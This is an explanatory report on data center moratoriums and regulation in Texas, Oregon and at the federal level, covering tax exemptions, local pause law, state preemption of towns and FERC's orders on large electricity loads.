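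A Democrat also won the race for attorney general (Evans, 2026, *Texas election results*). That office represents state agencies in court, so the state would probably defend a pause, though a judge might not uphold it.

Any letter Hinojosa sent as governor would lack the force of law, which was her own objection to Abbott's standards. When data center companies endorsed them, she replied that "guidelines from the governor aren't laws" and asked what would happen if companies didn't comply, according to her campaign's *Hinojosa on Data Center Companies Supporting Abbott’s Data Center Plan*.

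### The 2027 session

Democrats won the Texas House for the first time in more than two decades and ousted the Republican lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, according to *Democrats flip Texas House amid generational wave* (Downey, 2026). They had flipped 22 seats by the morning after the election, according to *A Flip In The Texas House* (Coggins, 2026). Republicans had won 88 of the 150 seats in 2024, so Democrats would have about 84 if that count holds. Republicans kept the Senate and can block any bill there if they vote together. The new lieutenant governor will preside over the Senate and would usually assign bills to committees, but senators write their own rules and could reduce the role.

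| Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| January 12 | The legislature convenes |
| January 19 | Hinojosa takes office |
| March 12 | End of the 60 days in which the chambers normally pass only bills that the governor calls emergencies |
| May 31 | The regular session ends |
| June 20 | Last day for Hinojosa to sign or veto bills from the session |
| September 1 | Most new laws take effect |

Hinojosa can bring the first votes forward by declaring data centers an emergency subject, which would let both chambers pass bills before March 12.

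A law takes effect at least 90 days after the session ends, unless two-thirds of all the members of each chamber (100 representatives and 21 senators) vote for it to take effect immediately. With about 84 Democrats in the House, Hinojosa would need about 16 House Republicans and at least six Senate Republicans for that.

This creates a gap in her plan. She told KTAB that the moratorium would be "in place until we pass those laws," which could mean lifting it in May or June. Developers could then spend the summer getting permits under the old rules, as companies in Arizona rushed to apply before the tax freeze. To prevent that, she would have to keep the pause until September or write the new laws to cover permits issued over the summer.

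### The tax exemption and its repeal

The legislature created the data center sales tax exemption in 2013. House Bill 2712, which Abbott signed in 2015, added a 20-year version for the largest projects. To qualify, a company has to occupy at least 250,000 square feet, invest $500 million over five years and create 40 jobs. It then pays no state sales tax, normally 6.25 percent, on its servers and other eligible purchases.

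Texas is also among the minority of states that exempt data centers' electricity from sales tax. A 500-megawatt site running at 80 percent of capacity and paying $50 per megawatt-hour would save about $11 million a year in tax on its electricity alone.

The exemption cost the state about $14.6 million in the two-year budget for 2014–15 and is projected to cost $3.3 billion in the two-year budget for 2028–29, or about $1.65 billion a year, according to the Texas Senate Committee on Finance's *Minutes* (2026). *Texas Data Center Tax Exemption Faces Serious Legislative Risk* (Warner and Thornton, 2026) incorrectly describes the $3.3 billion as revenue the state forgoes today.

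Earlier forecasts were much too low. EnergyCapital HTX reports that the state expected to lose $130 million in fiscal 2025 but lost just over $1 billion. The new projection could also be too low if construction continues at its recent pace, or too high if a moratorium slows it.

Joan Huffman, the Republican who chairs the Senate Finance Committee, told The Texas Tribune (2026) in April that the exemption's cost was "unsustainable." By November 9, she had filed a bill to repeal it, according to Marley (2026).

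Mesa reports that 23 of the 31 senators back the repeal bill. Democrats have at most 15 seats, so at least eight of the 23 must be Republicans. That is also more than the 21 Senate votes needed for the repeal to take effect immediately, if all 23 senators would vote for that. The Texas constitution requires bills that raise revenue to start in the House, so a House version will probably have to pass first. With a Democratic majority in the House and a governor who wants repeal, this is the part of Hinojosa's program most likely to become law. It might have passed without her, since Abbott had also called for an end to the tax break.

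A harder question is whether to cancel exemptions that companies already have. Warner and Thornton report that senators discussed this at a hearing on July 27. If the repeal covers only new projects, the 138 data centers that had qualified by July could keep their exemptions for many years, and the state would recover much less money. If it also covers existing projects, their owners will argue that they built in Texas because of a 20-year promise. The owners might sue, and other industries might trust the state's incentives less.

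Reason Foundation's *Texas’ data center tax exemptions are good tax policy* (2026), written as testimony for that hearing, defends the exemption by arguing that tax policy should be broad and consistent. But the Texas exemption, like Virginia's, applies only to large investors, so it isn't especially broad.

### What developers and analysts expect

Hinojosa's pledge has left the Texas industry uncertain about its future, according to Kearney and Crooks (2026) in *Texas data centers face uncertain future after Hinojosa wins governor’s race*. The Data Center Coalition nevertheless said its members would keep building, The Dispute Index reports. Both accounts could be right, because companies that already hold permits can build during a moratorium on new ones, while companies still waiting for permits don't know when they could start. President Trump said he would work with states that want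 data centers.

The day after the election, Foxhall (2026) wrote in *Under Hinojosa, Texas data center approvals could stay paused* that the pause on permits could continue until the legislature acted. Abbott has since ended it, so Hinojosa would have to start a new one, and companies have about two months to get permits before she could do so.

TD Cowen's analysts expect those permits to make an early deal with her less likely. Developers may have less reason to compromise once they hold permits that her moratorium wouldn't affect. Those without permits might lobby Republican senators to pass some kind of law, because that would end the pause. That pressure to lobby is probably the strongest practical argument for a moratorium, but it exists only if developers believe that TCEQ will comply and that the courts won't intervene.

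Republican senators must also consider their own voters. Kearney and Crooks report that in an October University of Houston poll, 79 percent of likely Texas voters supported limits on the number of data centers.

### More power for communities through state law

Hinojosa doesn't want the state to make these decisions permanently. At a roundtable in Lubbock in July, she said there is more accountability when local officials who know their communities decide than when the governor's office is in control. The Texas Tribune reported that her plan would let local officials negotiate with developers or reject their projects.

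Many places in Texas lack that power now. In Harlingen, near the Mexican border, residents asked the City Commission to oppose a data center because of its water and electricity use. City officials said they couldn't intervene because the site was outside the city, according to The Texas Tribune. The county generally can't zone the land either, and only the legislature can change that.

The effect of giving counties a seat at the table would depend on which powers legislators grant them. A developer could still build over a county's objections if the county had only a right to negotiate. With zoning power or a veto, a county like Hill County could refuse a project without risking a $100 million lawsuit over whether it had the authority.

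Hinojosa's plan would move power from towns to the state only during the moratorium, when the state would decide for every community, including those that want a data center. Afterward, counties would have more control than ever, but only if the Republican Senate agrees to give it to them.

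## How do local and state pauses work together in Oregon?

Oregon's cities and counties, unlike most Texas counties, clearly have the power to pause construction, but a 1980 state law sets the procedure and limits how long a pause can last. Several cities used that law in 2026, and the state separately restricted tax breaks, the use of state land and environmental permits. A city's pause and the state's permit pause stop different approvals, so a developer who gets past one may still have to wait for the other.

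### The 120-day limit

In the state's moratorium law (*Oregon Revised Statutes* 197.505 to 197.540), the Oregon Legislature declared that a local moratorium can harm property owners, as well as neighboring governments' plans for housing and jobs, but that a limited one may be "both necessary and desirable."

Before adopting a moratorium, a city or county must notify the state's Department of Land Conservation and Development at least 45 days before the final public hearing, hold that hearing, and make written findings that justify the moratorium. The law accepts two kinds of justification.

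The first is a shortage of public facilities, such as water, sewers and roads (the electric grid apparently doesn't count). The city has to show how much capacity it has left and how much new development would need, and limit the moratorium to the areas that would run short.

A city that wants time to write data center rules usually relies on the second, a "compelling need." On urban land, the city must find that its existing rules can't prevent "irrevocable public harm" and explain why milder measures wouldn't work. It must also find that the moratorium leaves enough room for housing and industry, that the harm it prevents outweighs the effects on neighboring governments, and that the city has the resources to finish its new rules before the moratorium ends.

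| | Facility shortage | Compelling need, urban land | Compelling need, rural land |
|---|---|---|---|
| First period | Six months from when the city adopts a plan to fix the shortage, due within 60 days | 120 days | No fixed limit |
| Each extension | Up to six months | Up to six months | Not specified |
| Number of extensions | Three | Unclear | Not specified |

Oregon's city pauses last 120 days because they fall in the middle column of the table. A city that could prove a facility shortage might keep a moratorium going for about 26 months. A county with a work plan and a schedule might be able to pause data centers on rural land even longer.

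To extend a 120-day moratorium, the city must hold another hearing, give the department 14 days' notice, and find that the problem still exists and that the city is making reasonable progress on it. The limit of three extensions is in the section on facility shortages, and it isn't clear whether the limit also applies to the other kind of moratorium.

Anyone whose interests a moratorium substantially affects can challenge it before the Land Use Board of Appeals, a state tribunal. The board accepts a city's facts if substantial evidence supports them, but it can throw out a moratorium because the findings are incomplete. *Thunderbird Hotels, LLC v. City of Portland* recounts how the board threw out Portland's moratorium in June 2007, after the city had extended it twice. Portland had not explained why it rejected a change that would apparently have allowed some development without worsening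 a shortage of road capacity.

In the same dispute, Oregon's appeals court ruled in 2008 that a city can't amend a moratorium without repeating the adoption procedure, according to the case notes in Oregon Public Law's *ORS 197.520*. A city that finds a loophole in its data center moratorium would therefore have to give another 45 days' notice before closing it.

A city also can't avoid these rules by making a practice of delaying permits. If it does so, it has to adopt either a formal moratorium or a strategy for dealing with the shortage of public facilities. In 1999 the board decided that the city of Stayton had imposed a moratorium by refusing to consider annexation requests until it updated its inventory of buildable land, according to a State of Oregon digest of the board's rulings.

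### Oregon City

Oregon City, south of Portland, adopted its moratorium on November 4, 2026, the day after the midterm elections. The moratorium is very unlikely to have been a response to the results, because the 45-day rule would have required the city to notify the state by September 20. That was also several weeks before Governor Tina Kotek paused environmental permits.

If the moratorium took effect on the day of the vote, its 120 days end on March 4, 2027. A six-month extension would keep it in force until early September. To hold the extension hearing on the last day, the city would need to notify the state by February 18.

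| City | Adopted | Latest date to notify the state | 120 days end | End with a six-month extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hillsboro | July 27, 2026 | June 12, 2026 | November 24, 2026 | Late May 2027 |
| Woodburn | September 14, 2026 | July 31, 2026 | January 12, 2027 | Mid-July 2027 |
| Oregon City | November 4, 2026 | September 20, 2026 | March 4, 2027 | Early September 2027 |

Oregon's legislature meets from January and can sit until about the end of June. Without an extension, all three moratoriums would expire before legislators finished. Even if extended, Hillsboro's would expire about a month before they finished.

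The notice period also gives developers at least 45 days to file an application before a planned moratorium, and Oregon judges a complete application by the rules in force when the developer filed it. An Oregon city can't block these filings by acting quickly, as some cities in other states can.

### Hillsboro

Hillsboro, west of Portland, is the center of Oregon's technology industry and has a large cluster of data centers. Its council voted unanimously for a moratorium at a special meeting on July 27. *Hillsboro approves data center moratorium* (Bartholomew, 2026) reports that the city was the first in Oregon to stop land use applications for data centers. Hood River had passed a data center resolution in April, but *Data center pause renewed by Hood River City Council* (Walker) describes it as largely symbolic.

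Hillsboro's moratorium covers new and expanded data centers and battery storage sites, but only where they are a "primary use" of the property. City of Hillsboro's *Land Use Moratorium Enacted on Data Centers & BESS Facilities* (2026) explains that a data center meets this definition if it exceeds any one of these limits:

- 20 percent of the floor area on the site
- 20 percent of the original construction value
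- 20 percent of the site's electrical capacity, or 20 megawatts

These tests let a manufacturer keep a server room. A factory with 100 megawatts of electrical capacity could still apply if it wanted 15 megawatts of servers in a small part of the building, since they would use 15 percent of its capacity. A factory with 200 megawatts could not apply with a 25-megawatt server hall, which would use only 12.5 percent of its capacity but exceed the 20-megawatt limit.

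Projects whose developers applied before July 27 can continue. The city is writing its new rules in two phases. In October, the council unanimously approved zoning rules for where data centers can go and how developers must seek approval. Building standards and environmental rules are due in winter and spring 2027, after studies of the local effects. The City of Hillsboro's *Data & Energy Storage in Hillsboro* (2026) says the city needs these studies for the rules to withstand legal challenges.

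The council scheduled a November 17 vote on extending the moratorium by up to six months, according to The Portland Focal's *Hillsboro Weighs Extending Data Center Moratorium as City Drafts Environmental Rules* (2026). An extension requires progress, and the October zoning is good evidence of it.

The original findings look more open to challenge. The City of Hillsboro's *Data Centers in Hillsboro* (2026) explains that the findings "do not conclude" that data centers harm the city's environment or economy, only that there are enough questions to justify a study. But the statute requires a city to show that its current rules can't prevent irrevocable harm, and a developer could argue that a list of questions isn't enough. The usual 21-day deadline for appealing the July vote passed in August, but an extension of the pause could probably be appealed separately.

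The work has also taken staff away from other projects. Hillsboro warned that changes to its housing rules might move more slowly during the moratorium.

### Woodburn, Salem and the counties

Woodburn, between Portland and Salem, acted before any developer had applied. It notified the state on July 31, according to City of Woodburn (2026), and its council voted 45 days later, on September 14. The moratorium stops the city from accepting, reviewing or approving proposals for new data centers but doesn't affect other industry, according to City of Woodburn's *Woodburn Declares A 120-Day Data Center Moratorium* (2026). OPB's *Woodburn council passes moratorium on new data centers* (2026) reports that city officials doubt Woodburn could supply the water a large data center might need. If they can prove that it couldn't, the city may have grounds for a longer moratorium based on a facility shortage.

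The developer Verrus had already filed an application for a $5.1 billion data center in Salem, so a moratorium on new applications would probably not cover the city's largest project.

News reports have differed on whether Salem had a moratorium. In early August, OPB's *Clackamas County to consider data center moratorium* (2026) listed Salem among the cities that had passed one. A month later, Daily Tidings' *Washington County Will Not Pause New Data Center Projects for Now* reported that Salem was still going through the required process. The earlier report may have counted a decision to start that process as a moratorium.

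Clackamas County, which includes Oregon City, was also still working on a pause in early September. It had no data centers on its unincorporated land, but its code allowed them in three industrial and business zones. Commissioner Paul Savas said at an August meeting that he would rather act than "get an application that we're not prepared for."

County staff advised the commissioners to wait. *Data Center Potential Policy Options* (Johnson and Huegel, 2026), a memo to the commissioners, pointed out that the legislature might pass statewide rules in 2027 that would make any new county rules obsolete. A change to the zoning code takes at least six months, and staff had no time for another one until 2028 unless the commissioners dropped other work. Some of that work was on housing rules that the state required.

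Staffing also matters legally, because a county has to find that it can finish its new rules while the moratorium is in force. Clackamas could hardly make that finding for a 120-day moratorium if the work takes six to nine months, unless it counted on an extension. Wanting to wait until the legislature acts may not justify a moratorium, since the Land Use Board of Appeals decided in 2015 that avoiding duplicate zoning changes doesn't justify one.

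Washington County declined to adopt a moratorium. Its commissioners instead agreed to draft a resolution acknowledging residents' concerns and described the result as "a de facto moratorium." This is misleading because no agency is withholding a permit. Daily Tidings reports that the county would still have to approve a data center that met all its criteria, and its code has no specific rules for data centers. If staff began to stall applications, state law would require a formal moratorium.

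Hillsboro is in Washington County, so a developer the city turns away could look for county land nearby. Beaverton and Tigard, two other cities in the county, also decided against a moratorium, but a large data center seemed unlikely in either.

By September, pressure was growing on councils elsewhere. Dozens of residents packed Eugene's city hall to ask for a moratorium (Graham, 2026, *Eugene residents call for moratorium on data centers*). In Portland, a council committee voted 4–0 for a resolution against nondisclosure agreements with data center companies. An amendment committed the council to pursue a moratorium or zoning limits on hyperscale data centers (Willamette Week, 2026, *Council advances resolution opposing NDAs in data center talks*).

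### What the state did

Oregon started regulating data centers before any city paused them. A 2025 law, the POWER Act, created a separate class of electricity customers for data centers and other users above 20 megawatts. Johnson and Huegel report that on July 7, 2026, the state's utility commission used the law to let Portland General Electric raise rates by 29.7 percent for data centers and cut them slightly for households and small businesses.

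In early 2026, the legislature considered pausing some tax breaks for data centers. Kotek was then trying to expand the enterprise zone program, which exempts new business investment from property tax (McCarty, 2026, *Oregon lawmakers advance one-year moratorium on tax breaks for data centers*). The resulting law, House Bill 4084, took effect in early June. For one year, it stops new exemptions for data centers in urban and suburban enterprise zones.

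The law's effect on the industry is limited. Data centers save more than $450 million a year in Oregon taxes, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New Oregon Law Impacts Data Center Development Statewide* (2026). Companies keep their existing tax breaks, as do planned projects that had approval. New projects can still apply for property tax relief under a separate state program. The pause covers only urban and suburban zones, so it has little effect in the rural east, where Amazon has built its largest campuses.

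Governor Tina Kotek moved toward broader limits during her reelection campaign. She first supported local pauses but noted that current law didn't allow a statewide ban, according to Daily Tidings' *Oregon Governor Backs Local Data Center Pauses* (2026). OPB's *Gov. Tina Kotek says she now supports a data center moratorium* (2026) reports that she endorsed a moratorium in a speech at a protest outside the state capitol on September 8. She also ordered a pause until July 2027 on data center projects that involve state land.

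Local officials in eastern Oregon expected the land order to make little difference, according to OPB's *Kotek’s push against data centers unlikely to slow expansion in Eastern Oregon* (2026). A developer can avoid it by building on private land and keeping power lines and pipes off state property.

Kotek's October request that the Department of Environmental Quality pause air and water permits was much harder to avoid, because a large data center generally needs an air permit for its backup generators. She didn't need the legislature or any findings of harm, because the moratorium law applies only to cities, counties and special districts. An Oregon city that asked its staff to stop issuing permits this way would break state law. Kotek's office described the permits as "within the agency's administrative authority."

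Kotek acted even though the advisory committee she had set up in January was leaning against a moratorium. Its recommendations were due in October, but in August members indicated that they would instead recommend more cooperation between state and local governments and more transparency from the industry, according to Newsberg's *Kotek data center advisers won't say moratorium* (2026). However, the committee's survey found widespread opposition to new data centers, and a poll for OPB found that nearly two-thirds of likely voters favored a temporary ban. Kotek's main opponent also supported a moratorium.

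### Two pauses on one project

The state's pause covers some projects that local pauses don't. Developers who applied in Hillsboro before July 27 are exempt from the city's moratorium but must still wait for any environmental permits they don't yet have. The same is true of Verrus in Salem. Washington County has no moratorium, but a large data center there would also have to wait for its air permit.

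But the permit pause doesn't stop a developer from locking in the existing zoning rules. Suppose a company files a complete application in Washington County in December 2026. The county reviews it under the 2026 zoning code and approves it in the spring. The company can't get its air permit until July, but it can then build under that code even if the county has since adopted stricter rules. Hillsboro's moratorium prevents the company from filing, so the new rules will apply. A city that wants stricter zoning therefore still has a reason to adopt its own moratorium.

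The pauses also end at different times. Kotek's permit pause is due to end in July 2027, soon after the legislative session. Oregon laws normally take effect on January 1 of the year after they pass, so developers could have about six months to get permits under the old rules unless legislators set an earlier date or Kotek extends the pause. Four Democratic legislators have called for a three-year moratorium on new data centers, according to News Register's *Lawmakers propose moratorium on large data centers in Oregon* (2026).

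### The objection from eastern Oregon

More than a dozen large data center campuses have opened in recent years along the Columbia River in the Lower Umatilla Basin, most of them Amazon's. Towns there depend on the industry for revenue, and local officials complained that Kotek had paused permits without consulting them.

On October 20, Umatilla's city council declared an emergency "due to the threat of widespread financial loss." OPB reports that councilors feared losing millions of dollars in tax revenue from data center companies. They hoped the declaration would persuade Kotek to reverse her decision and let construction continue, rally other towns or help prepare for legal action. City Manager Dave Stockdale argued that Umatilla shouldn't have to wait "until investments are abandoned" to act.

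Kotek's office replied that she had paused the permits because Oregonians "expect thoughtful, responsible decisions about data center development." This explains why she acted but doesn't answer the complaint about consultation. A city that wanted a moratorium would have had to give 45 days' notice, hold a hearing and weigh the effects on its neighbors, but Kotek did none of this for the towns that would lose revenue.

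Rural officials had a voice earlier in the process through Dan Dorran, the Umatilla County Commission chair, who sat on Kotek's advisory committee. But the committee was leaning against a moratorium, so his seat there probably made the October decision more surprising.

The size of the loss is harder to judge. Existing data centers can keep operating and paying what they owe, so only revenue from new buildings and expansions is at risk. As in Early County, Georgia, much depends on whether the developer waits or builds elsewhere. The towns' fear is reasonable, but a nine-month delay alone wouldn't cost them the full value of the planned projects.

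Opinion in the region is also divided. Sykes, a commissioner in neighboring Morrow County, said in September that the state should leave the decision to counties. Jim Doherty, a Republican formerly on the same county board, traveled to Salem to speak at the protest where Kotek announced her position. "The honeymoon is over," he said. At Umatilla's council meeting, two of the three residents who spoke had concerns about data centers, and one of them, Mary Cahill, wondered whether the town relied too much on the industry's money.

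## Can states overrule towns, and can Washington overrule states?

A state can usually overrule a town on data centers, because towns have only the powers their state gives them. Congress could overrule both, since it can regulate nearly anything that affects interstate commerce. So far it has mostly let states and local governments decide where data centers can go.

### How states overrule towns

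A state's most direct way to stop a project that a town wants is to forbid the town from approving it, as Maine's vetoed bill would have done. The permit pauses in New York and Oregon have much the same effect.

West Virginia has done the reverse. House Bill 2014, which Governor Patrick Morrisey signed in April 2025, exempts large data centers that the state has certified from county and city rules on zoning, noise and lighting. Power plants built to serve them can get the same exemption. County commissions get no vote on these projects, and counties keep only about 30 percent of the property tax on them. In Tucker County, residents who oppose a gas plant for data centers near the small towns of Davis and Thomas have had to contest its state air permit instead.

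Pennsylvania can reach a similar result through its courts, without a data center law. Courts there presume that a town can't entirely exclude a lawful kind of business, so a total ban is likely to fail unless the town can justify it on grounds such as public health. A developer who wins can ask for permission to build on its own site, even if the town would have preferred another. Towns can avoid this by zoning some land for data centers, or by planning jointly with their neighbors so that one town takes the data centers for the group. Michigan has a similar rule, which the developers used in their case against Saline Township.

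A state can also set a minimum standard and let towns go further. In 2025 Virginia's legislature passed a bill that would have made local governments require a noise study before approving any site of 100 megawatts or more near homes or schools. The bill would also have let them require studies of the effects on water, farmland, parks and historic sites. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it. Pennsylvania's legislature passed a law in July 2026 that makes data centers report their energy and water use, according to *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments’ Ability*, a report by Center for American Progress Action, the advocacy arm of a left-leaning think tank. The report also describes a New Jersey law that makes utilities write special rules for data centers to protect other customers. Laws like these rarely conflict with local rules, because few towns regulate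 electricity.

Home rule gives towns limited protection, because in most states the legislature can still override a city's rules. Voters in Denton, a home-rule city north of Dallas, banned fracking in November 2014. Six months later, the Texas legislature passed and Governor Greg Abbott signed a law prohibiting such bans, and Denton repealed its own. Texas legislators could override San Marcos with one bill, though a Democratic House and governor make that unlikely for now.

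A few states give cities more protection. In Colorado, a home-rule city's ordinance prevails over state law on purely local matters. But in 2016 the state's supreme court struck down a fracking ban in Longmont, a home-rule city, because oil and gas production also concerned the state and the ban conflicted with state law. A data center that draws 500 megawatts from a regional grid would be just as hard to call purely local.

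### The arguments for local and state control

A Fox News opinion piece, republished by News Radio KOTA as *From New York to Texas, states should respect local control* (2026), states the case for local control well. It treats electricity prices as the one serious problem that crosses town lines. It argues that once that problem is solved, the remaining ones are mostly noise and traffic, which affect the same people who get the tax revenue and construction jobs, so those people should decide whether a data center is worth it.

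The piece relies on the Coase theorem, the idea in economics that a business and the people it bothers can reach an efficient deal without a regulator if everyone's rights are clear and bargaining is easy. If a site is worth $50 million to a developer and the noise does $10 million of harm to the town, the developer can pay the town $20 million and both gain. If the noise does $80 million of harm, no payment would satisfy both sides, and the developer goes elsewhere. A statewide ban would stop the project in both cases, and a law like West Virginia's would let it go ahead in both.

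Some towns have bargained well. Lancaster, Pennsylvania, got limits on noise and water use, plus $20 million for economic development and sustainability. In Richland Parish, Louisiana, teachers received bonuses of up to $51,000 because construction of a data center had raised local sales tax revenue. That revenue will fall when construction ends, but a state official who had blocked the project would have had trouble justifying that to the teachers.

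The theorem fails, though, if some of the people affected aren't part of the bargain. Suppose the first project also adds $60 million to electricity bills in other counties. The developer and the town would still sign, although the project now does $70 million of harm and is worth only $50 million. In response, the piece cites a promise to the White House by more than 200 companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, to pay for all the power infrastructure their data centers need. Such a promise is hard to enforce and doesn't obviously cover higher capacity prices in the PJM region.

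The best argument for a state rule is Senator Warnock's point that towns undercut one another. Local Progress' *No Buildout For Billionaires*, a guide for local officials by a network that opposes the industry's expansion, describes companies that quietly seek approval for several sites at once, expecting some to fail. A town that asks such a company for $20 million may lose the project to a neighbor that asks for $5 million. Local Progress wants towns to respond by using their own powers more firmly, but that doesn't help a town whose neighbor is desperate for the project.

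Reliability is another reason for state control. In July 2024, about 60 data centers in Virginia switched to backup power at once after an equipment fault, and the grid lost roughly 1,500 megawatts of demand. Local Progress describes this as a narrow escape from blackouts. The danger came from all the data centers reacting to the same fault, so a county board reviewing just one of them would have missed it. Abbott's spokesman made a related argument for the governor's pause, telling The Texas Tribune that ERCOT was tracking an increase of more than 500 percent in peak demand and that fewer than 10 percent of data centers had answered the state's questions about their power and water use. A town has even less chance of getting those answers.

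The two sides are most convincing about different harms. A state that set the conditions for power, shared water and disclosure but left zoning to towns would address most of both sides' arguments. West Virginia's law is hard to defend with either side's arguments because it took control of noise and lighting away from counties, and these affect hardly anyone outside the county.

### What federal law already controls

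No federal agency approves data centers as such, but federal law sets some of the terms on which companies can build and power them.

| Subject | Federal role | What states and towns keep |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Regulating wholesale sales and interstate transmission | Retail rates, who may sell power to a data center, siting and construction |
| Air pollution | Setting minimum standards | Issuing most permits; stricter limits if they want them |
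| Land | Deciding what gets built on federal property | Zoning nearly everywhere else |

The first row is the work of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). FERC also regulates the regional grid operators, including PJM and New York's, but not most of what ERCOT does, because Texas has kept its grid largely separate from those of other states. Abbott could therefore ask his own appointees to hold up grid connections, an option that most governors lack. Kathy Hochul has no such authority over New York's grid operator, so her order relied on environmental permits.

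Federal changes can also limit the effect of state air permits. In September 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency indicated that developers could start building the parts of a site that emit no pollution before they had an air permit. In a state that follows this interpretation, pausing air permits would delay the generators but not necessarily the building.

Federal land could matter more in the West, where the federal government owns more than half of Oregon and about 80 percent of Nevada. Local zoning generally doesn't bind the federal government on its own land. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, for AI data centers. A private company that builds on one would still normally need an air permit, usually from the state.

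### FERC's orders on large loads

In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to write national rules for connecting large loads to the transmission system. His department asserted that FERC already had jurisdiction over these connections, according to White & Case. States had long treated them as a state matter, so federal rules would have been a considerable shift. The proposal drew more than 3,500 pages of comments, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions* (2026).

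On June 18, 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) issued separate orders giving each of the six grid operators it regulates 60 days to show why its existing rules for large customers were reasonable or suggest changes. *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reports that the orders stopped short of what the Trump administration had wanted. They did not themselves change any operator's rules (Foley & Lardner, *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*), but Commissioner David LaCerte said that FERC would dictate the solutions if the operators failed to act (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*).

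In the PJM version, *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), FERC claims exclusive authority over the studies grid operators use to determine whether their transmission lines can serve a large load and what they would have to build. The cost of that construction goes into transmission rates, which FERC regulates. The order suggests that these studies should take 60 to 90 days and apply to new sites with a peak demand of at least 50 megawatts. States keep control of retail sales and of all siting and construction decisions.

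Federal and state regulators can both help decide who pays for a new transmission line. Suppose a grid operator builds a $100 million line because of a data center. FERC decides how the region's utilities share the cost. If one utility's share is $40 million, its state commission then decides how to split that between the data center and households. FERC describes its job as preventing unfair cost shifts among transmission customers, and it leaves shifts among retail customers to the states. A state with a weak large-load tariff therefore can't count on federal regulators to protect its households from these costs.

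FERC applied the same line against PJM in the fall. PJM had proposed a plan that could cut power to large electricity users in its 13 states during shortages (Aton, 2026, *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*). It was aimed at those that hadn't brought matching new generation with them. On October 9 FERC rejected most of the plan, finding that the cutoffs intruded on state jurisdiction and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). It accepted PJM's definition of a large load and a registry of such customers, according to Troutman Energy Report. The ruling protected state authority but left PJM without a tool for keeping power on during a shortage.

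The grid operators filed their proposals on November 16, close to the deadline under the full 90-day extension FERC had offered. PJM proposed studying new power plants and new large loads together in a one-year review (Howland 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). That is much longer than the 60 to 90 days in the June order, though a combined study covers more. FERC had apparently not ruled on the proposals by early December.

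Faster studies would remove only one cause of delay, because a developer could get its answer from PJM in 90 days and still lose a zoning vote.

### The 2025 attempt to halt state AI rules

The Constitution doesn't let Congress order a town council to approve a project, but Congress can make the council's refusal unenforceable. It did something similar for cell towers in 1996. Towns can still zone them, but they can't shut out wireless service altogether and must decide on applications within a reasonable time.

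Congress may have come close to overriding state and local data center rules by accident. In May 2025 the House voted 215–214 for a large budget bill that included a ten-year halt on enforcing state and local laws that limited or regulated AI models and systems. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove the halt before the bill became law. People still disagree about whether the halt would have covered data centers.

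Center for American Progress Action argues that the bill's halt on state laws would have covered data centers. The bill defined an AI system as "any data system, hardware, tool, or utility" that operates at least partly using AI, and a data center is full of such hardware. The National Conference of State Legislatures read the bill the same way in 2025 and warned that states would lose authority over the permitting and construction of data centers. The advocacy group also argues that the bill's exemption for laws that streamline zoning and permitting to help AI spread makes sense only if the halt covered buildings.

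That last argument is weaker than it looks, because self-driving taxi companies also need permits and drone delivery companies need landing sites. The provision did not mention data centers, and it exempted general laws that treated AI like comparable technology. A noise limit for all industrial buildings would almost certainly have survived. A rule for any site above 50 megawatts probably would have too, although the group thinks New York's order would not have survived. A town's ban on "AI data centers" by name would have been less likely to survive than these general rules.

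But the bill might have mattered even if courts had eventually read it narrowly. It would have let private companies sue, according to the group, and a $100 million lawsuit was enough to make Hill County drop its moratorium within weeks.

The Trump administration has since been more careful. In a December 2025 executive order, it told officials to draft a law that would override some state AI rules, but not state rules on data center infrastructure. The order made an exception for "generally applicable permitting reforms," which could cover a lot.

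### The bills in Congress

Most of the newer proposals would add federal limits or duties. The table draws on *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026).

| Bill | Who it covers | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Ratepayer Protection Act | States | Make them consider standards for dividing the electricity costs of data centers |
| GRID Savings Act | Data centers of 150 MW or more | Make them cover the grid costs they cause |
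| GRID Act | New sites of 20 MW or more | Keep them off the grid |
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill | New AI data centers | Halt construction |

Senate Democrats blocked the Ratepayer Protection Act (H.R. 9340 in the House), which their leader, Chuck Schumer, called "toothless." He had a point, because the act would only have required state utility commissions to consider federal standards, an approach Congress has used since 1978. A commission has to examine each standard and explain its decision, but it can reject the standard. States such as Ohio and Oregon already have stronger rules than those they would have had to consider, so the act would have mattered mainly in states that had done nothing.

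The GRID Savings Act is closer to a national version of AEP Ohio's tariff. The GRID Act, which has sponsors in both parties, is much more drastic. It would protect households from most of the costs in the PJM region, but a 500-megawatt site would need its own power plant. For the next few years that plant would often use gas turbines, so people living nearby would get more pollution while everyone else got lower bills.

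Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York want to stop all construction. Sanders first called for a national moratorium in December 2025, and many of his reasons concerned AI itself. He warned that it could eliminate huge numbers of jobs, make a few billionaires richer and leave young people relying on chatbots for company. He argued that a pause would give democracy a chance to catch up.

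These reasons set Sanders's bill apart from nearly every state and local moratorium. A developer can address complaints about electricity bills by paying for power lines, but that would not address lost jobs. Ending Sanders's moratorium would make sense only after Congress had passed laws about AI. His reasons also support a national rule better than concerns about noise or water would, because a model trained in Texas can replace a worker in Maine regardless of Maine's zoning code.

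Republican leaders in Washington who oppose a national halt fear that blocking construction could slow the economy and weaken the country's position against China, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August.

### Trump and the next Congress

Levy describes Trump as perhaps the industry's biggest booster. When Trump criticized Abbott's pause in August, he said he was "not taking positions" but that data centers could be "bigger than oil" for Texas, The Texas Tribune reported. His administration has relied on FERC, federal land and voluntary promises from companies, and he has not asked Congress to make unwilling towns accept data centers.

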